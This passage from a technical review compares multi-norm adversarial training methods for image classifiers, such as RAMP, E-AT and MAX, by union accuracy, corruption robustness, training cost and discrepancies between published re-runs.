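In Jiang and Singh's test, RAMP is 1.7 points ahead of MAX and 4.2 ahead of E-AT. Its advantage comes largely from the snow attack, under which MAX and E-AT both do worst. E-AT is more accurate than RAMP under the sparse and JPEG attacks. RAMP's lead is wider on a ResNet-18, where it scores 25.9% against 20.6% for MAX and 18.8% for E-AT, again with a large gap on snow. Because the result depends so much on one type of attack, adding or removing a few attacks could change it.

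### Common corruptions and "universal robustness"

Jiang and Singh claim that RAMP has superior "universal robustness". They define this as the ability to withstand both unseen attacks and common corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, which occur without an attacker. The corruption benchmark averages accuracy over five fixed levels of severity, so here the two studies are comparable, though they trained their models separately:

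| Trained with | Clean (2022 study) | Corrupted (2022 study) | Corrupted (RAMP's study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4 | 71.6 | |
| L-infinity | 81.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| L2 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| L1 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| MAX | 80.1 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| E-AT | 79.1 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| RAMP | | | 75.5 |

On corruptions, RAMP beats E-AT by 4.0 points but trails the models trained on L1 alone and L2 alone by 2.7 and 1.7 points. On a ResNet-18, MAX (75.1%) also beats RAMP (74.3%). The claim therefore holds for the unseen attacks in Jiang and Singh's test, but not for corruptions.

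Robustness to corruptions also doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks. A model designed for corruptions, which Jiang and Singh call Winninghand, reaches 91.1% on the corruption benchmark but 0% against the six attacks together.

Multi-norm training makes a network less sensitive to corruption. In the 2022 study, corruption lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by 22.8 points and E-AT's by 7.8. But E-AT's clean accuracy is so much lower that the two models end up equally accurate on corrupted images. The L2-trained model loses 8.6 points, but its clean accuracy is 8.7 points higher than E-AT's, so it is a better choice than E-AT where bad weather and blur are expected but attacks are not.

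## Cost against union accuracy, and what re-runs found

Running more attacks per batch adds at most a few points of union accuracy and can triple the training time. That gain is uncertain, because two papers' results for the same method can differ by as much as the results for different methods.

### Training times

Croce and Hein timed each method on a single V100 graphics card, while Jiang and Singh used a single A100, which is newer. Times are comparable only within one card, because the speedup from V100 to A100 varies. E-AT ran 2.1 times as fast on the A100 as on the V100 with a ResNet-18, and 2.8 times as fast with a WideResNet-28-10.

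Training times in the table are the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs in a full CIFAR-10 run, assuming 30 epochs for MNG-AC, as in its developers' tests. Accuracies marked "(2022)" come from Croce and Hein's runs, for methods that Jiang and Singh timed but did not test at exactly these radii.

| Card | Network | Method | Seconds per epoch | Hours in all | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
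| V100 | ResNet-18 | SAT | 161 | 3.6 | 40.4 |
| V100 | ResNet-18 | E-AT | 160 | 3.6 | 42.4 |
| V100 | ResNet-18 | MSD | 306 | 6.8 | 43.9 |
| V100 | ResNet-18 | MAX | 466 | 10.4 | 44.0 |
| V100 | ResNet-18 | AVG | 479 | 10.6 | 40.1 |
| V100 | WideResNet | SAT | 925 | 7.7 | 45.7 |
| V100 | WideResNet | E-AT | 921 | 7.7 | 46.4 |
| V100 | WideResNet | MNG-AC | 1,500 | 12.5 | 43.3 |
| V100 | WideResNet | MSD | 1,554 | 13.0 | 46.9 |
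| V100 | WideResNet | MAX | 2,479 | 20.7 | 47.4 |
| V100 | WideResNet | AVG | 2,771 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| A100 | ResNet-18 | E-AT | 78 | 1.7 | 42.4 (2022) |
| A100 | ResNet-18 | RAMP | 157 | 3.5 | 44.0 to 44.6 |
| A100 | ResNet-18 | MAX | 219 | 4.9 | 44.0 (2022) |
| A100 | WideResNet | E-AT | 334 | 2.8 | 44.0 |
| A100 | WideResNet | RAMP | 660 | 5.5 | 44.6 to 45.8 |
| A100 | WideResNet | MAX | 1,048 | 8.7 | 47.4 (2022) |

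E-AT takes about as long as training on L-infinity alone, which takes 151 seconds per epoch on the ResNet-18 and 922 on the WideResNet. MSD improves on E-AT's union accuracy by 1.5 points on the ResNet-18 with another 3.2 hours of training, but by only 0.5 points on the WideResNet with another 5.3 hours. MAX is harder to justify, since it takes about 1.5 times as long as MSD and adds at most 0.5 points. MNG-AC takes nearly as long as MSD and scores 3.6 points lower.

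RAMP takes twice as long as E-AT because it runs two attacks per batch. Its ordinary training adds little time. On the ResNet-18, an epoch on unperturbed images takes six seconds, and the gradient projection takes 0.04 seconds.

On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh's times for one epoch, converted to hours, are:

| Network | E-AT | RAMP | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| XCiT-S | 10.6 | 22.6 | 28.2 |

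On ImageNet, RAMP saves only 16% to 20% of MAX's time, compared with 28% on the small CIFAR-10 network. It skips the L2 attack, which has five steps, but keeps the L1 attack, which has 15.

### Counting the starting model

On Croce and Hein's V100, 80 epochs of MAX take about 37,300 seconds and 80 epochs of E-AT take 12,800. Fine-tuning an L-infinity model with E-AT for three epochs takes 480 seconds, about 1/27 of a full E-AT run. If the L-infinity model has to be trained first, its 80 epochs add 12,080 seconds, bringing the total to 12,560. That is only 2% less than training with E-AT from scratch, with about the same union accuracy (42.2% against 42.4%).

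Longer fine-tuning changes the comparison. The next table gives times on the A100, assuming 80 epochs for every starting model, at 78 seconds per epoch for L-infinity training and six for ordinary training. The accuracies come from both groups' papers:

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Minutes, starting model free | Minutes in all | Clean (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 15 epochs of E-AT | 20 | 28 | 76.0 | 40.0 |
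| L-infinity model, 3 epochs of E-AT | 4 | 108 | 82.7 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity model, 15 epochs of E-AT | 20 | 124 | 84.6 | 43.2 |
| L-infinity model, 3 epochs of RAMP | 8 | 112 | 81.5 | 42.9 |
| L-infinity model, 15 epochs of RAMP | 39 | 143 | 83.0 | 44.9 |
| E-AT from scratch | | 104 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| RAMP from scratch, λ = 5 | | 209 | 81.2 | 44.6 |
| MAX from scratch | | 292 | 80.4 | 44.0 |

Training on L-infinity and then fine-tuning with RAMP for 15 epochs takes half as long as MAX and gives higher clean and union accuracy. It takes about two thirds as long as RAMP from scratch. The 15-epoch results appear to be single runs, so the 0.3-point lead over RAMP from scratch means little, but the time saving does not depend on that lead.

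Starting from an ordinary model is by far the quickest way to get a multi-norm model without using anyone else's robust weights. It takes about a quarter as long as E-AT from scratch but loses some accuracy, mostly on clean images.

Croce and Hein describe 15 epochs of E-AT fine-tuning as about equal to MAX, at 43.2% against 43.3%, but their results table lists 44.0% for MAX, a gap of 0.8 points.

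### RAMP and E-AT at equal compute

Papers usually compare RAMP and E-AT after the same number of epochs, which gives RAMP twice the computation. Pairing the ResNet-18 fine-tuning runs by training time gives a fairer comparison:

| E-AT epochs | RAMP epochs | Clean, E-AT | Clean, RAMP | Union, E-AT | Union, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
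| 10 | 5 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| 15 | 7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 43.2 | 43.8 |

Three epochs of RAMP take about as long as six of E-AT, so an equal-time comparison falls between the first two rows. In the shortest runs, RAMP has no clear advantage over E-AT in union accuracy. When both train for the time of ten E-AT epochs, RAMP's union accuracy is 0.8 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

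Even the 0.8 points are uncertain. The E-AT result for each number of epochs seems to come from a single run, and the three-epoch run reached 41.2%, one point below the average of five other runs.

RAMP's union accuracy improves more with longer fine-tuning than E-AT's does. However, E-AT would need 20 to 30 epochs to match the computation in RAMP's longest runs, and neither paper reports an E-AT run of that length.

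On ImageNet, one epoch of RAMP takes as long as 2.2 epochs of E-AT on the ResNet-50. The only ImageNet evidence on longer E-AT training comes from Croce and Hein's L2 model, which gained 0.6 points of union accuracy from two extra epochs. In Jiang and Singh's runs, RAMP leads E-AT by 3.1 points on the ResNet-50, so giving E-AT equal time would probably not close the gap. The E-AT result itself is a larger source of uncertainty than the difference in training time.

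### Stronger attacks on a published model

The largest drop for an unchanged model was in MSD's union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0%, but Croce and Hein measured 41.4% when they attacked the released model with APGD. They attribute the difference to their stronger evaluation.

That probably explains most of the 5.6-point drop, but the L-infinity radius also changed. Croce and Hein used 8/255, or 0.0314, and Maini and colleagues used 0.03. The model's accuracy falls from 82.1% without an attack to 43.1% at the larger radius. If it fell at a constant rate as the radius grew, the extra 0.0014 would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, nearly a third of the drop.

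When Croce and Hein trained MSD themselves, it reached 43.9% under the same attacks, 2.5 points more than the released model. Judging MSD by its released model would therefore have underrated the method by more than the gap between E-AT and MAX.

### E-AT in a second group's hands

Jiang and Singh ran E-AT themselves on many of the networks that Croce and Hein had used. The table compares the union accuracies. The last seven models are fine-tuned, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet:

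| Model | Croce and Hein | Jiang and Singh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 42.4 | 40.5 | −1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, from scratch | 46.4 | 44.0 | −2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | −1.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 46.2 | 45.1 | −1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 48.7 | 47.9 | −0.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 50.1 | 50.5 | +0.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | +0.4 |
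| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.7 | 17.8 | −3.9 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 26.7 | 23.4 | −3.3 |

(Jiang and Singh tested the ResNet-18 at L2 radii of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.5. Both gave 40.5%.)

Croce and Hein tested the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images, and Jiang and Singh used all 10,000. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is enough to explain all five differences for those models.

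Croce and Hein ran only the two APGD attacks, whereas Jiang and Singh ran the full AutoAttack. The difference probably has little effect on the results. When Scionis and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on an L-infinity model that Croce and Hein had also tested, the two sets of results agreed to within 0.3 points in every norm. But that model had almost no L1 robustness for a stronger attack to reduce, so the agreement is weaker evidence about L1 attacks on E-AT models.

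Croce and Hein kept the most robust checkpoint from each run of the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, while Jiang and Singh kept the last. Robustness often declines late in training. In Yan and colleagues' runs, which also picked L1 or L-infinity attacks at random for each batch, a similar network had 40.4% union accuracy at its best checkpoint and 35.1% at the end. The choice of checkpoint could therefore account for the whole 1.9-point difference.

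None of these explains the ImageNet results well. Even if Croce and Hein had tested only 1,000 ImageNet images, the standard error on the ResNet-50 would be about 1.3 points, a third of the difference. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy (58.0% and 58.2%) and L-infinity accuracy (27.3% and 26.9%) are nearly unchanged. The loss is in L1 accuracy, which falls from 24.0% to 18.8%. On the XCiT-S, L1 accuracy falls from 28.4% to 23.8%, while L-infinity accuracy rises by 1.7 points.

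This looks like a difference in training. For the ResNet-50, Jiang and Singh list half the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size that Croce and Hein used. For the XCiT-S, they list a fifth of the learning rate and a third of the batch size. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so despite the lower learning rates, the ResNet-50 may have moved further from its starting weights than in the original run, while the XCiT-S may have moved less. Too little training therefore seems unlikely to explain both drops in L1 robustness. Running E-AT with both sets of hyperparameters in the same code would show whether the hyperparameters caused the drops.

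### Whether RAMP improves on E-AT for the WideResNet

For the WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch, whether RAMP beats E-AT depends on which E-AT run is the baseline. RAMP's best result, 45.8%, is 1.8 points above Jiang and Singh's own E-AT run but 0.6 points below Croce and Hein's.

Random seeds are unlikely to have caused the 2.4-point difference between the two E-AT results, because Croce and Hein's three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Checkpoint selection doesn't explain it either, since both groups used the final checkpoint of this network. Differences in code are a more likely cause, because Croce and Hein had not released theirs for this experiment and Jiang and Singh had to write their own. A small test set could also contribute. If Croce and Hein tested all three runs on the same 1,000 images, and those images were easier than average, every run would score higher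 without increasing the standard deviation.

It is more reliable to compare RAMP and E-AT within one group's code, since whatever lowered E-AT's score in Jiang and Singh's runs probably affected RAMP as well. In those runs, RAMP scores 2.4 points higher than E-AT but takes twice as long to train. However, each method's score appears to come from a single run, and nobody knows whether RAMP would gain as much in Croce and Hein's set-up.

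The comparison with MAX is less certain, because Jiang and Singh give no union accuracy for MAX on this network at the usual radii. If MAX's score dropped as much under their code as E-AT's did, it would be about 45.0%, just below RAMP's. If it didn't drop at all, MAX would still lead RAMP by 1.6 points.

On a ResNet-18 at the two unusual sets of radii, RAMP led MAX by 1.5 to 2.7 points with training from scratch, but by at most 0.3 points after fine-tuning.

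The ResNet-18 comparison at the usual radii combines results from two groups. Jiang and Singh compare RAMP's last checkpoints with Croce and Hein's best checkpoints for every other method, which puts RAMP at a disadvantage. The NCAT and S2O papers also appear to reuse earlier baselines, so the same E-AT result can appear in several papers without anyone having reproduced it.

### When "union" means an average

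Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained E-AT and RAMP again as baselines for a method that trains one copy of a network per task and periodically averages the copies' weights. They define union robustness as the mean of the accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks, and they leave out L1. Their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 include:

| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Reported "union" |
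|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 50.7 |
| MSD | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 | 52.5 |
| E-AT | 72.7 | 35.0 | 55.7 | 45.3 |
| RAMP | 82.0 | 48.3 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Generalist, L-infinity and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 55.7 |

(The tables label RAMP "RMC", but the reference number is the one that the text gives for RAMP.)

E-AT's 45.3% is an average. Its union accuracy in the same tests can't exceed its L-infinity accuracy of 35.0%, which is below the 42.4% union accuracy that Croce and Hein reported. The average also puts a network trained only on L-infinity 5.4 points above E-AT, but in Croce and Hein's tests, which include L1, such a network has 6.3% union accuracy and E-AT has 42.4%.

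Which method wins also depends on the definition. Generalist leads RAMP by 3.8 points on average accuracy. If an attacker could choose the norm, Generalist's accuracy would be at most 46.2% and RAMP's at most 48.3%, even if the attacker didn't use L1.

The E-AT baseline is also much weaker than in either earlier paper. Compared with Croce and Hein's results, its clean accuracy is 9.2 points lower, its L-infinity accuracy 8.0 points lower, and its L2 accuracy 10.7 points lower. Using a WideResNet did not help, although it added four points of union accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests. Wang and colleagues say they used each method's public code, but they also describe shared training settings, including a ResNet-18 weight decay seven times Croce and Hein's. If they applied that weight decay to E-AT, it might explain part of the drop in accuracy.

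Their RAMP result is odd in a different way, because its L-infinity accuracy is 2.8 points higher than Jiang and Singh reported with λ = 2, but its L2 accuracy is 11.0 points lower. The re-trained network therefore looks much like one trained on L-infinity alone. An L1 test would show whether it has any L1 robustness.

The RAMP paper also lists an average as union accuracy. Its impossible 38.5% for the L-infinity model before fine-tuning is the mean accuracy over the three norms from Croce and Hein's table.

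Even true union accuracies are comparable only when they are measured with the same attacks and radii. The figures above therefore cannot be compared with Madaan and colleagues' original MNG-AC results, Dai and colleagues' four-attack union accuracies or CURE's certified accuracies.

### The 2026 audit

Scionis and colleagues audited 20 public CIFAR-10 models at the usual radii under one protocol. The audit could have settled some of these disagreements if it had included E-AT, MNG-AC or RAMP models. Its only multi-norm model, by Maini and colleagues, had 35.5% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, whereas Croce and Hein measured 43.1% for the released MSD model. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the 7.6-point gap, so the audit may have tested a different model from the same group.

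The audit also shows that a ranking at one radius may not hold at another. In L2, the Maini model and a newer model trained only on L-infinity switch order at a radius larger than the usual one. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved at least five places in the L2 ranking as the radius changed.

Testing a model's robustness can take more computation than fine-tuning the model. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image for AutoAttack in L2. At that rate, testing 1,000 images in three norms would take up to 23 million passes, about seven times the 3.3 million needed to fine-tune a CIFAR-10 model with E-AT for three epochs. Using all 10,000 test images would take up to 70 times as many passes as the fine-tuning.
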